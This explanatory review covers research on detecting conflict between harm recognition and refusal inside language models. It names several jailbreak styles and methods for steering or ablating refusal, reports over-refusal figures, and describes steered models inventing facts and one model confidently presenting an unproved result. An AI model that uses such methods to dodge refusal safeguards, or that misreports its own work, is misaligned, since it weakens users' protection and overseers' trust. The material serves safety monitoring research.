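Reblitz-Richardson also tested what refusal depends on in OLMo-3 by copying part of the moral representation from one request to a similar one and measuring how much the model's responses changed. Copying more of the representation increasingly changed moral judgements, but the effect on refusal levelled off at what a single harm direction could achieve. About three quarters of the input that causes refusal lay outside the moral representation. So OLMo-3 can represent much about why a request is wrong without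 using it to decide whether to refuse. The test used only 42 pairs of requests, and other models may differ. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal drew on broader moral content.

### Reading harm across layers and tokens

Latent Guard depends on one position in the prompt. *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes SIREN, a detector that uses a model's internal activations from every token and every layer. At each layer, SIREN averages the activations over all the tokens and trains a linear probe to predict whether the text is harmful. It keeps only the activation entries with the largest probe weights, and a small neural network combines these across layers, giving more weight to layers whose probes performed better. On a model with 4 billion parameters, SIREN trains only 14 million, while a conventional guard model of that size fine-tunes all 4 billion.

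The researchers compared SIREN with guard models built from the same four base models. They measured performance with F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses harmful cases or flags harmless ones. SIREN's average scores over seven benchmarks were 3.3 and 3.9 points higher than those of the two versions of Qwen3Guard, and 9.3 and 15 points higher than those of the two versions of Llama Guard 3. SIREN's averages ranged from 85.6 to 86.7.

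SIREN had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on data from the same seven benchmarks and could have learned each one's definition of harm. A test on reasoning text from three other models is more informative, since SIREN had not trained on that benchmark. It still outperformed the guard models by an average of 11.2% in F1 at the 8-billion-parameter size. On unfinished text, it averaged over the tokens written so far and outperformed a version of Qwen3Guard designed for such text.

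These results show that a model's activations contain enough information to classify harm well, but not that the model itself recognises the harm. SIREN learns from labelled examples and may combine information that the model never brings together. SIREN also detects only harmful content, not refusal. It could supply the harm half of a conflict score, but only if it read the activations of the model that was about to reply, because a separate model's activations would show how that separate model represents the text.

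### Harm that appears during the reply

Some jailbreaks lower the harmfulness reading before the model writes anything, but Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *HARC* that the signal often returns once the model starts to produce harmful text. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B and computed new harmfulness and refusal directions from the average activation over the first 32 tokens of a reply. The harmfulness direction runs from harmless replies to harmful ones, and the refusal direction from harmful replies to refusals. To get the harmful replies, they removed the original refusal direction so that the model would comply.

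They then applied these directions to successful jailbreaks. The harmfulness reading during the reply rose to about the level for openly harmful requests when the attacker had used a persona or reworded the request, but only part of the way when the attacker had hidden the request in code. The researchers measured each group at the token where its signal peaked, which biases the values upward, but harmless replies stayed low when measured the same way.

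Chua and colleagues describe the model as knowing what it is producing. A more cautious interpretation is that harmful text in the model's context, including its own reply, creates a harm signal. Either way, a monitor can use the signal, but only after the model has written some of the harmful text.

The paper also reports a strong refusal signal during these replies, but this finding is less convincing because the new harmfulness and refusal directions overlap. Their cosine similarity at one late layer is 0.27 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Anything that raises the harmfulness reading will therefore tend to raise the refusal reading too, even if the model is no more inclined to refuse. Subtracting one reading from the other to get a conflict score would cancel part of the signal, especially in Qwen.

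### Training the conflict away

HARC is short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, a fine-tuning method meant to make the two signals rise together. Let p_harm be the cosine between the activation at the end of the instruction and the harmfulness direction, and let p_ref be the cosine between the activation at the end of the prompt and the refusal direction. For a harmful request, training tries to reduce this penalty:

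penalty = max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_ref)

Suppose a model recognises a request as harmful but is about to comply, with p_harm at 0.6 and p_ref at 0.1. The harmfulness term is 0 and the refusal term is 0.4, so the penalty raises only p_ref. For a harmless request, the penalty is max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref), which is 0 when neither reading is positive. Similar penalties apply to the reply. Two more terms train the model to write refusals to harmful requests and keep its predictions on harmless text close to the original model's.

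The formula doesn't link the two readings, since each term would have the same effect without the other. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the coupling happens indirectly, as training changes the activations and they recompute the directions every 200 steps. After training, the harmfulness and refusal directions were much more similar at the targeted layers.

They compared HARC with the unmodified models and five other methods. Refusal fine-tuning uses the same training examples as HARC but without the coupling. DPO trains on pairs of safe and unsafe replies. Circuit Breakers and RepBend change how a model represents harmful requests, and CAST adds a refusal direction while the model runs. The attack score in the table is averaged over four kinds of jailbreak. The paper calls it an attack success rate, but its appendix defines it as another model's rating of harmfulness, rescaled from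 1–5 to 0–1. Over-refusal is the share of prompts refused on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to mistake for harmful ones.

| Method | Llama attack score | Llama over-refusal | Qwen attack score | Qwen over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.430 | 0.109 | 0.632 | 0.091 |
| Refusal fine-tuning | 0.157 | 0.239 | 0.257 | 0.339 |
| DPO | 0.067 | 0.488 | 0.324 | 0.165 |
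| Circuit Breakers | 0.120 | 0.113 | 0.509 | 0.057 |
| RepBend | 0.078 | 0.878 | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| CAST | 0.355 | 0.283 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| HARC | 0.092 | 0.035 | 0.133 | 0.026 |
| HARC, then DPO | 0.015 | 0.100 | 0.260 | 0.057 |

The attack score alone isn't enough to judge a defence, since RepBend protected Qwen by making it refuse every harmless request in the set. HARC cut the attack score by more than three quarters in both Qwen and Llama while reducing over-refusal, and average scores on five tests of general ability hardly changed. Adding DPO helped Llama but roughly doubled Qwen's attack score.

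Coupling accounts for only part of the improvement. In a separate comparison on three of the attacks, the refusal examples and the term that preserves ordinary predictions lowered Llama's attack score from 0.492 to 0.233 without any coupling. The full method, which couples at both the prompt and the reply, lowered it to 0.120. Coupling only at the prompt gave the same score, and coupling only during the reply gave 0.113. In Qwen, coupling only at the prompt gave 0.147, better than the full method's 0.173. The main evidence for coupling at both positions is lower over-refusal, which was clear in Qwen but amounted to a difference of about one prompt in Llama.

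HARC also worked on larger models, but it increased over-refusal. Llama-3.1-70B's attack score fell from 0.618 to 0.064, while its refusals on CoCoNot, another set of prompts for measuring over-refusal, rose from 2.0% to 7.4%. For Qwen-2.5-72B, refusals on the same prompts rose from 2.7% to 14.8%. Anyone who can retrain the model can undo the protection with about 160 harmful examples.

After HARC training, persona attacks and reworded requests raised both signals, which largely removed the mismatch a conflict detector would look for. Requests hidden in code still looked harmless on both measures because they produced little harm signal for the penalties to strengthen. A conflict detector would miss most of them for the same reason.

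### An illustrative conflict score

In a model without such training, we can combine the two readings into one number. The following score is an illustration with invented readings, not a tested method. We first put the readings on a common scale by subtracting the average over a reference set of requests and dividing by the standard deviation. Calling the standardised harmfulness reading h and the standardised refusal reading r, the score is:

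c = h − r

| Invented case | h | r | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful request, which the model refuses | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Harmful request that the model recognises but doesn't refuse | 2.1 | −0.8 | 2.9 |
| Harmless request that the model refuses | −1.0 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| Ordinary request, which the model answers | −1.2 | −1.1 | −0.1 |

A large positive score means that the harm signal is much stronger than the inclination to refuse, so the model may be about to comply with something it represents as harmful. A large negative score means that the inclination to refuse is much stronger than the harm signal, which suggests over-refusal. A score near zero means that the two signals are both strong or both weak, so a plainly harmful request that the model is inclined to refuse gets almost the same score as an ordinary request that it is inclined to answer.

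To avoid the false alarms that subtraction gives on innocent requests, we can take the smaller of h and −r, which is positive only when harmfulness is above average and refusal is below average. The four cases then score −2.0, 0.8, −1.5 and −1.2, so only the second, the harmful request that the model is about to answer, has a positive score. To look for over-refusal, we can take the smaller of −h and r, which is positive only for the third case, where it is 1.0.

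All of these numbers depend on the reference set. Suppose a request has a raw harmfulness reading of 12. Its h is 0.5 relative to a test set that is half harmful, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4. The same model state gives an h of 2.5 relative to everyday traffic, which is mostly harmless and might have a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 2.

The rarity of a score also depends on how strongly the two readings are normally correlated. If their correlation is ρ, the standard deviation of c is √(2 − 2ρ). At a correlation of 0.8, this is about 0.63, so a score of 2.9 is more than four and a half standard deviations from the average. At a correlation of 0.1, it is about 1.34, and the same score is only about two standard deviations away. Any error in one reading also changes the score by the same amount. For example, if a question mark at the end of an instruction raises h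 by 1 without changing r, c rises by 1 even though there is no more conflict.

If neither reading reflects the harm, no choice of reference set or formula can detect it. A completely disguised jailbreak might produce an h of −1.1 and an r of −1.0, which gives a score of −0.1, the same as for the ordinary request. New readings during the reply may reveal the harm, though perhaps only weakly if the request was hidden in code.

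Failing to recognise harm and failing to refuse it are different faults. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of requests written in code or other encodings, explains that refusal rates can't distinguish them and that they need opposite remedies. If the model recognises the harm, developers need to repair the step from recognition to refusal. If it doesn't, they need more or better safety data. A conflict score could help in principle, because it would be high when the model recognises the harm but doesn't refuse, and near zero when it doesn't recognise the harm. But the score depends on measuring recognition accurately, and the researchers withdrew their own attempt to separate the two faults with a probe. The probe appeared to work on 14 encodings under a standard statistical test, but on only two under a stricter control.

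## When written reasoning disagrees with the first judgement

The conflict scores described so far suit a model that starts its reply right after reading the prompt. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought first, so it can commit to a refusal at the end of the prompt, partway through the reasoning, or in the step from reasoning to answer. Later reasoning can also overturn an early tendency to refuse, and a score measured at the end of the prompt would miss that change.

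### Holding the reasoning fixed

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) measured how much the outcome depends on the reasoning in four open models. Three of them (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B) learned to reason by training on a stronger model's outputs, a method called distillation. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, was trained to apply a written safety policy in its chain of thought, a method called deliberative alignment.

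For each of 1,946 prompts, some clearly harmful and some borderline, each model wrote five chains of thought and then five answers from each chain. An automatic grader scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. If a model decides before it reasons, answers from different chains should vary no more than answers from the same chain. If instead every answer from one chain scores 0 and every answer from another scores 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 across all of these answers but 0 within each chain.

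All four models showed this pattern on many prompts, to varying degrees. In GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation within a chain was only 0.003, but that model refused so often that its answers varied little anyway. When a model always refuses a prompt, we can't tell whether it decided immediately or reached the same conclusion in every chain.

A reading taken at the end of the prompt can estimate how likely the model is to refuse, but it can't identify which runs will end in refusal. The model hasn't sampled a word by then, so its activations are the same in every run of a given prompt. If it goes on to refuse in half the runs and comply in the other half, all of them get the same score. Picking out the runs that are heading towards compliance requires a later reading.

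The researchers took 32 prompts whose outcome depended almost entirely on the chain of thought. To find out when the outcome was settled, they cut each chain after every sentence and had the model finish it ten times. The outcome was often settled after the first sentence in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, while in GPT-OSS-20B it developed gradually.

Small differences in that first sentence had large effects on the score. For one request about identity theft, an opening that described someone asking the model for instructions scored 0 in all 15 runs, while an opening in which the model was "trying to figure out" how someone might do it averaged 0.98. The same two sentences gave 0.13 and 1.00 in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was distilled from the same teacher. The phrase "trying to figure out" doesn't explain the difference by itself, because another opening that contained it averaged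 0.18.

Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distilled models may copy the form of deliberation without its full function. But GPT-OSS-20B is more than twice the size of the distilled models, so the researchers can't attribute the difference to training alone. Whatever the cause, a detector might need only one reading after the first sentence for the distilled Llama model, but several for GPT-OSS-20B.

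A single direction also explains refusal less well in reasoning models. Yamaguchi and colleagues computed refusal directions from the end of the prompt and from the chain of thought. Removing these directions made all four models more compliant, but less reliably than in models that answer at once. It also typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. Measuring activations along one such direction probably misses part of what makes a reasoning model refuse.

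### Steering with and without the reasoning

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of the activations from that of the text. They steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B away from refusal on 100 harmful instructions it normally refuses, while varying what happened to its chain of thought.

| Chain of thought | Steering during the answer | Instructions the model complied with |
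|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0% |
| Original, held fixed | Yes | 39% |
| Removed | Yes | 70% |
| Written again under steering | Yes | 94% |
| Written again under steering | No | 48% |

Steering failed to reverse most refusals when the original reasoning was left in place. The model processes its chain of thought as it writes the answer, so arguments for refusing can restore a signal that steering has weakened. When the model wrote new reasoning under steering, both the text and the activations favoured compliance. The new text alone reversed almost half the refusals.

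The experiment didn't include a run with the reasoning removed and no steering, so some of the 70% could come from the removal itself. That would make the original reasoning look more protective than it was. The 39% is also the best result across layers, and the experiment covers only one distilled model. The researchers noticed that the original chains stressed ethical reasons and the steered ones left them out, but they didn't test whether those sentences caused the refusals.

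Even so, the gap between 39% and 94% is large enough that neither the activations nor the text is a reliable guide alone. A model with a weak refusal signal at the end of the prompt may still refuse if it then writes a good case for refusing. To catch a disagreement between the activations and the text, a detector would have to compare them after the reasoning and before the answer.

Yang, Meier and colleagues propose a defence that detects a refusal signal in the activations and then suppresses the chain of thought, so that the reasoning can't override the signal. This would help only when the first signal is sound. In their own experiment, the activations were compromised and the original reasoning kept the model refusing.

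### Decisions encoded before the reasoning starts

Other researchers find that the outcome can largely be predicted before the model starts reasoning. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a linear probe on the activation at the first token of the chain of thought in four open models, including GPT-OSS-20B. The probe predicted whether the final answer would be a refusal with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. A probe given only the identity of that token did little better than chance. Probes at earlier positions were weak for most of the prompt and improved sharply near its end.

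The reasoning after the first judgement rarely changed the outcome. When the researchers stopped a chain of reasoning after 20% of its length and sampled several answers from that point, the answers mostly agreed with each other. They also looked for places where the text switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. In about 74% of these switches, the model was already giving the same kind of answer at least 95% of the time. Written doubt is therefore a poor sign of real conflict, and a detector that counted these switches would mostly flag cases where the answer was already settled.

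These findings are compatible with those of Yamaguchi and colleagues, who traced individual sentences only on prompts with split outcomes. Ri and colleagues averaged over a broad mix of prompts, most of which presumably have one likely outcome. The probe may also detect how blatant a request is rather than the model's decision, since models refuse blatant requests more often than subtle ones.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used steering to test whether an early signal influences a different decision, namely whether to call an external tool. In Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, a probe predicted the decision before the first reasoning token with an AUROC above 0.90 on two benchmarks. Its accuracy fell early in the reasoning and recovered by the end. The probe's predictions before and after the reasoning agreed more than 80% of the time.

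The researchers then steered along the early direction. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether they pushed for or against a tool call. Steering along an unrelated true-or-false direction reversed no decisions.

When steering changed the model's decision, the written reasoning often justified the new one. A user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. On one benchmark, two other models acting as judges agreed on how to classify 58 cases in which steering had led Qwen3-4B to call a tool. In 53 of them, they judged that the model had invented facts or user intentions to support the call.

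Steering also tended to lengthen the reasoning, sometimes without changing the decision. On the same benchmark, when steering Qwen3-4B against calling a tool failed to change its decision, its average chain grew from 208 tokens to 477. Unusual length might therefore be an easy-to-measure sign of internal disagreement, although hard questions also produce long chains.

*Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports a similar result for ordinary questions. Steering along the early probe's direction changed more than half of the answers, and the models then made up premises or drew conclusions that their premises didn't support.

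However, an early commitment isn't always final. Reblitz-Richardson describes a deliberating model whose refusals depend on harm much as OLMo-3's do, but can be changed by reasons. Reasons that excused a request turned a firm refusal into compliance, and incriminating reasons made the model refuse a harmless request. An early reading of such a model can't serve as the final prediction, but it is still useful because a detector can compare it with the later state.

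### Where the refusal signal drops

If a model recognises a harmful request but still complies, its refusal signal must weaken at some point. Two studies looked for where this happens in some of the same DeepSeek distilled models, and one found it at the start of the reasoning and the other at the end.

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to separate refusals from ordinary answers and applied it at every token. In poorly aligned models, the refusal score rose, stayed high through most of the reasoning, and then fell abruptly at the last few tokens, which are a fixed sequence that closes the chain of thought. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop. The researchers traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens. When they disabled about 3% of the heads, the attack success rate fell below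 10%.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, found that the drop occurs at the first token of the reasoning. They measured it using refusal directions from ordinary chat models built on the same base models. Before that token, while the reasoning model processed a harmful prompt, its readings were fairly close to its chat counterpart's. Forcing the reasoning to begin with a single safety-related word such as "Safety" cut the rate of harmful answers from 37.4% to 4.5% in the distilled Llama model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the smaller Qwen one.

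The two measurements probably capture different things. Yin and colleagues took their refusals from a set of harmful requests and their ordinary answers from everyday conversations, so the probe may partly respond to a harmful subject. Its score would then stay high while the reasoning discussed that subject, whatever the model was inclined to do. The comparison by Yang, Yu and colleagues could instead miss an inclination to refuse. A chat model's first generated token often begins an apology, while these reasoning models nearly always start with a word like "Okay", even when they go on to refuse. If the direction used in the comparison is partly tied to the wording of refusals, it will give a low reading at "Okay" whether or not the model later refuses.

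This also explains how Ri and colleagues could predict outcomes so well from the same position. Even if the average reading along one direction falls for every prompt, a newly trained probe can use other differences that remain between the eventual refusals and compliances.

Interventions at both points changed behaviour, so both drops may be partly real. But the first reasoning token would be a bad place for a conflict detector to read refusal, because harmfulness would be high and refusal low even for many requests that the model was about to decline. Reading refusal just before the final answer is safer, provided the builders check that the refusal probe isn't just tracking the topic.

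Yin and colleagues already use something close to a conflict score: the absolute difference between the average refusal score on the plateau and the score at the end. They fine-tuned the model on the examples with the largest gaps, which worked about as well as ordinary safety training while using less than 2% of the data. Using the absolute value as an alarm would be a mistake because it ignores the direction of the change. A fall from 0.9 to 0.2 and a rise from 0.2 to 0.9 both give 0.7, but the rise means the model has become more inclined to refuse.

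### Following a probe through the reasoning

A monitor can read every token rather than just one. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) did this in seven reasoning models, using a probe to predict whether the final answer would be harmful. They call the resulting series of scores a probe trajectory.

Scores from single tokens were very unstable, moving by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next on a scale from 0 to 1. Across 28 combinations of model and training data, a probe that used only the last token had an average AUROC of 72.0%, compared with 92.5% for a probe that pooled all the tokens so far. The pooling method keeps the largest value of each of the probe's internal features, so a brief but strong signal isn't lost among thousands of routine tokens. Averaging over tokens did almost as well, which suggests that combining many readings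 matters more than how they are combined.

The right time to take a reading depends on what it is meant to predict. The harmfulness probe improved gradually as it processed more of the reasoning, and the level at which its score settled was among the most useful features. For mathematical errors, by contrast, the monitor reached nearly its best accuracy after about 5% of the reasoning.

The case closest to internal conflict is a chain of thought that looks safe but leads to a harmful answer. This happened in 3% to 12% of samples, depending on the model and dataset. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the probes detected roughly 40% of these cases. Detecting even this many is useful because the text alone gives a monitor little evidence. There were too few cases to tell whether the shape of the trajectory improved detection over a single pooled score.

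A trajectory shows how a signal changes, but not whether the written reasoning causes the change. Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, tested this with a method called Concept Walk. They averaged Qwen3-4B's activations over each reasoning step and measured each average's cosine similarity with a safety direction. The prompts were requests for music playlists, some of them hateful or harmful. Halfway through each chain, they inserted a fluent but flawed step, such as a remark that musical taste is subjective, and let the model continue.

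When the inserted step changed the final decision, the safety reading shifted and stayed shifted for several steps. When it didn't, the reading moved briefly and then returned to its earlier course. A lasting shift could therefore indicate that the model is relying on its written reasoning, while a quick return would suggest that the reasoning has little effect on the decision.

The contrast results partly from the method, because a model that accepts a flawed step writes different text, which produces different activations. Li and colleagues studied only one small model, had few harmful prompts left after filtering, and derived their safety direction from the model with its reasoning switched off. The method requires inserting an error and regenerating the chain of reasoning, so it suits offline tests better than live monitoring. Developers could use it to learn which kinds of request need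 activation readings during the reasoning and which need only an early reading.

### A mismatch signal in GPT-OSS-120B

All these approaches infer disagreement by comparing readings with each other or with text. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* (2026) reports a single direction that tracks the disagreement itself. The researchers studied GPT-OSS-120B, a larger relative of GPT-OSS-20B. They steered the model, and they also started its chain of thought with text they had chosen, which let them vary the prompt and the reasoning separately. They found three directions in the residual stream with different effects.

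| Direction | What it represents | What steering does |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | How harmful the request seems before any deliberation | Shifts behaviour smoothly, but damages the model's abilities when strong |
| Mismatch | Whether the reasoning fits the prompt | Produces immediate compliance in one direction, and self-doubt and loops in the other |
| Refusal | Whether the model refuses | Traps the model in endless deliberation |

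The researchers interpret refusal in this model as having three parts. Reading the prompt produces a quick harmfulness signal, which they call intuition. The model then reasons explicitly for or against answering in its chain of thought. The mismatch signal influences whether this reasoning can override the intuition.

Steering the mismatch signal changed how readily the model acted on its reasoning, which the study describes as trust. Turning the signal down made the model behave as if its reasoning fitted the prompt, and it complied almost at once. Turning it up made the model express doubt about what it had written and recheck it, and it could get stuck repeating these steps.

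The refusal direction separated the cases best of the three, but steering along it broke the model's reasoning instead of producing a clean refusal. This makes the mismatch result harder to interpret. If steering along refusal also causes endless deliberation, and steering a tool decision lengthens the chain of thought in other models, loops may be how a reasoning model reacts to a strong disturbance. The immediate compliance is better evidence that mismatch has a specific role, since we wouldn't expect a general disturbance to shorten deliberation when steering one way and prolong it when steering the other way.

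A direct mismatch reading would be attractive for a conflict detector because it would measure the relation between judgement and reasoning without subtracting two scores that have different scales and errors. But the evidence comes from one model, and the researchers tested the signal as a way to steer the model, not as a deployed detector. Using it as a detector would require other evidence, such as how often the reading rises in ordinary use, whether a high reading predicts a bad answer, and how many harmless cases it flags.

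The signal might also respond to the wrong kind of mismatch. Reasoning that wanders off the subject fits the prompt poorly, so it could raise the signal even when it is harmless. A persuasive excuse for answering a harmful request may fit the prompt very well and leave the signal low. A useful test would take reasoning chains that the model wrote without interference and compare those that lead it to answer a request with a high harmfulness reading against harmless chains that ramble.

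A monitor also can't measure mismatch until there is some reasoning to compare with the prompt. If the outcome forms gradually in GPT-OSS-120B, as it does in its smaller relative, the monitor should track the signal throughout the chain and act before the final answer begins. It would have plenty of tokens to work with if the model loops, but very few if the model complies immediately. Because immediate compliance is the more dangerous failure, the monitor would need to start at the first sentence of reasoning.

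## Competing answers and emotion-like features

Two parts of a model's computation can also support different answers to a question unrelated to harm. These conflicts are good test cases for a detector because researchers often know both the right answer and the competing one. They resemble a conflict that psychologists have studied in people for decades.

### Conflict monitoring in people

In the Stroop task, people see colour words in coloured ink and have to name the ink. When the word RED appears in blue ink, they respond more slowly and make more mistakes than when the word and the ink match. Because reading is so well practised, the word prompts them to say "red" when the correct answer is "blue".

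*Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control* (Botvinick, Braver and colleagues, 2001) proposed conflict monitoring theory, an influential account of how people handle competing responses. According to the theory, the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain, detects competition between responses and prompts other regions to focus attention on the task. It only has to react when two incompatible responses are active at once, without identifying the right one.

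The theory measures conflict with a quantity called energy, borrowed from research on neural networks. For two responses that inhibit each other, this comes to:

conflict = w × a₁ × a₂

Here a₁ and a₂ are the activations of the two responses, and w depends on how strongly they inhibit each other. Suppose w is 1 and the word RED in blue ink activates "red" at 0.7 and "blue" at 0.6. The conflict is then 0.42. If the word and ink match, the activations might be 0.9 and 0.05, for a conflict of 0.045. Two weak responses of 0.1 each give 0.01. In the theory's simulations, high conflict on one trial increased attention on the next.

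Multiplying two readings, like taking the smaller of them, gives a high score only when both are high. But multiplication works only if the readings can't be negative. Standardised probe scores are often negative, and scores of −1.0 and −1.5 multiply to 1.5 even though both signals are unusually weak.

The theory predicts that people do better on a conflicting trial if the previous trial also conflicted, because their attention is already focused. Many experiments have found this pattern, called conflict adaptation. A major objection is that memory could produce it without any conflict detector. If the same stimulus appears twice in a row, people can repeat their last response. Mayr, Awh and Laurey (2003) found adaptation in a related task only when the exact stimulus repeated. Later experiments that excluded repetitions have often, but not always, found adaptation.

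### Stroop tasks for models

*Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (Hu, 2025) looked for the same pattern in 13 open models that process both images and text. Each image contained two colour words, and the model had to name the ink of each in order. The two words never shared a colour, so a model couldn't succeed by repeating its last response. In 12 of the 13 models, the correct answer for a conflicting second word had a higher average log probability when the first word also conflicted.

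Qwen2.5 VL 72B Instruct, which answered every item correctly, was the exception. Hu suspects the task was too easy for it to show the effect. That explanation is uncertain, because a model less than half its size also answered every item correctly and did show the effect.

A model could also produce this pattern without monitoring conflict, because its first answer stays in its context while it writes the second. If the first word is RED in blue ink, the answer "blue" shows that the task is to name the ink. The answer "red" to RED in red ink doesn't show this, because it also fits reading the word. Hu acknowledges that conflict may help models understand what the task requires.

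Hu then searched InternVL 3.5 4B for internal features that respond to conflict, and found a group in layers 24 and 25. These features were more active on a conflicting second word when the first word also conflicted. Removing them raised errors on conflicting second words from 17.5% to 59.2% when the first word matched its ink, and from 2.5% to 20.8% when it didn't. Errors on matching second words hardly changed. So this model relies on these features to name the ink color when the word names a different one.

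It is less clear that the features represent conflict. They are active in many unrelated contexts and have no obvious interpretation. Removing them sometimes made the model repeat the word "ink" instead of naming a colour. They may help the model follow instructions in general, which would matter most when an instruction goes against a strong habit. A detector based on them would probably flag a lot of ordinary text.

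In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models give the wrong answer when answers compete. They gave 54 open-weight models a text version of the Stroop task, with a written colour label in place of the ink colour, and compared the results with human data.

| | Accuracy when word and colour match | Accuracy when they conflict | Answers on conflicting trials that gave the word itself |
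|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 92.6% | 55.5% | 37.6% |
| People | 97.6% | 92.5% | 4.2% |

In about 84% of their errors on conflicting trials, the models gave the word itself, which was the expected competing answer. Interference exceeded the human level in every model family. The models' scores across the 13 tasks in the battery share a dimension closely tied to model size, but larger models were not consistently closer to people. All but three of the models answered without reasoning first, so we can't tell from these results how well reasoning models would avoid giving the word.

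Researchers also can't tell from answers alone whether two responses competed. A model that wrongly answers with the word might have represented the correct colour strongly, or it might have barely registered the instruction. Only the first case is an internal conflict. To tell them apart, researchers would need to measure the signal for the correct colour on trials where the model answers wrongly.

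### Choosing between contradictory documents

A model can settle a conflict without mentioning it. *Hidden Commitment* studied questions that came with two documents supporting incompatible answers. Models often gave one side's answer as if nothing contradicted it, even when the prompt asked them to disclose disagreements. This is a problem for search assistants and other systems that answer from retrieved documents.

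In Qwen 0.8B, a very small model, the researchers found a direction in the residual stream whose sign tracks which document the answer relies on. Steering along it changed which document the model used, so the direction helps determine the answer. They found a similar signal in Gemma 3 1B, using labels that another language model had checked.

The signal for disclosing the conflict was weaker, appeared in later layers, and responded only partly to steering. So in these models, which source is used and whether the disagreement is mentioned can depend on different mechanisms, and a monitor for disclosure would need to measure that signal separately.

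The source-choice direction shows which source the model chose, but not whether the sources disagreed. A monitor would have to establish that separately, for example by having a second model compare the documents. The second model could also identify the chosen source by comparing the documents with the finished answer. The main advantage of reading activations is that the monitor could identify the choice before the model answers, in time for the system to request a reply that presents both sides.

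### Answer thrashing

Occasionally the competition is visible in the text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes "answer thrashing", in which the model switched back and forth between two answers during training. In one episode, while finding the area of a triangle, it reached the equation −(1/2)S = −12, which gives S = 24, but wrote 48. It identified the mistake, worked out 24 again, and wrote 48 again. The reasoning grew more agitated, with lines such as "I JUST TYPED 48 AGAIN" and a suggestion that a demon had possessed it. In the final reply, the model correctly derived 24 and then gave the answer as 48.

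The cause was a wrong label in the training data, which gave the model more reward for answering 48 than for the correct answer, 24. Researchers at Anthropic traced the 48 to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model processed the problem. They also applied an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations, to a token in the problem. The oracle described a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48. The model had apparently memorised 48 and then calculated 24.

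This episode fits the definition of internal conflict well, because a measurable internal feature favoured 48 while the written calculation led to 24. The feature was active before the first wrong answer, so a monitor could in principle have compared it with the calculation and flagged the mismatch. But the researchers found the feature only after choosing this transcript for detailed study. A general monitor would need to identify the memorised answer to any problem without knowing in advance what to look for.

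Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Mythos Preview gives the frequency as roughly 0.01% of training transcripts, about 70% lower than in Opus 4.6. If the 0.01% refers to Mythos Preview, the rate in Opus 4.6 was about 0.03%. Mythos Preview usually recovered and gave the correct output, but occasionally it gave up and returned something empty, such as a blank list.

The later card also revises the explanation. Mythos Preview sometimes thrashed over variable names in code, where no incorrect answer label was involved. Anthropic now suggests that memorised sequences in general can cause the behaviour. The company doesn't expect thrashing to be common outside training and saw no such distress during ordinary pilot use of Opus 4.6.

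### Emotion-related features

Researchers also found emotion-related features active during thrashing. In Opus 4.6, these included a feature for panic and anxiety, one for self-critical admissions of error, and, in some episodes, one for frustration. In Mythos Preview, average readings over 40 examples for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose sharply when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high while it thrashed, and returned to normal when it recovered. Readings for "safe", "content" and "calm" followed the opposite pattern.

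These features would make a poor conflict detector. Anthropic estimates that the panic feature was active in about 0.5% of Opus 4.6's reinforcement learning episodes, including many long chains of thought with no expressed distress. If thrashing occurred in about 0.03% of episodes, an alarm based on this feature would be right only about once in 15 times, even if it caught every case. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different system cards. Timing is another problem, because the average readings rose only after the model had given the wrong answer.

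The features also respond to difficulties that don't involve two competing answers. In one test, Mythos Preview had a single goal but no way to reach it, because a software tool it needed returned no output. It tried 847 times to get around the problem. The "frustrated" reading peaked early, and the "desperate" reading built up gradually.

A drop in these readings doesn't mean the model has solved its problem, either. When researchers gave Mythos Preview an inequality that couldn't be proved, the "desperate" reading rose as its attempts failed. It fell once the model settled for a trivial case with the free variables set to zero. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" then rose as the model confidently presented an incorrect final proof. A monitor that treated falling distress as success would have missed the error.

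Emotion readings may still work as a broad sign that something has gone wrong. Anthropic reports that signs of negative emotion sometimes helped it find and fix badly framed tasks during training. False alarms matter less in training because engineers can examine flagged transcripts later, without delaying a user.

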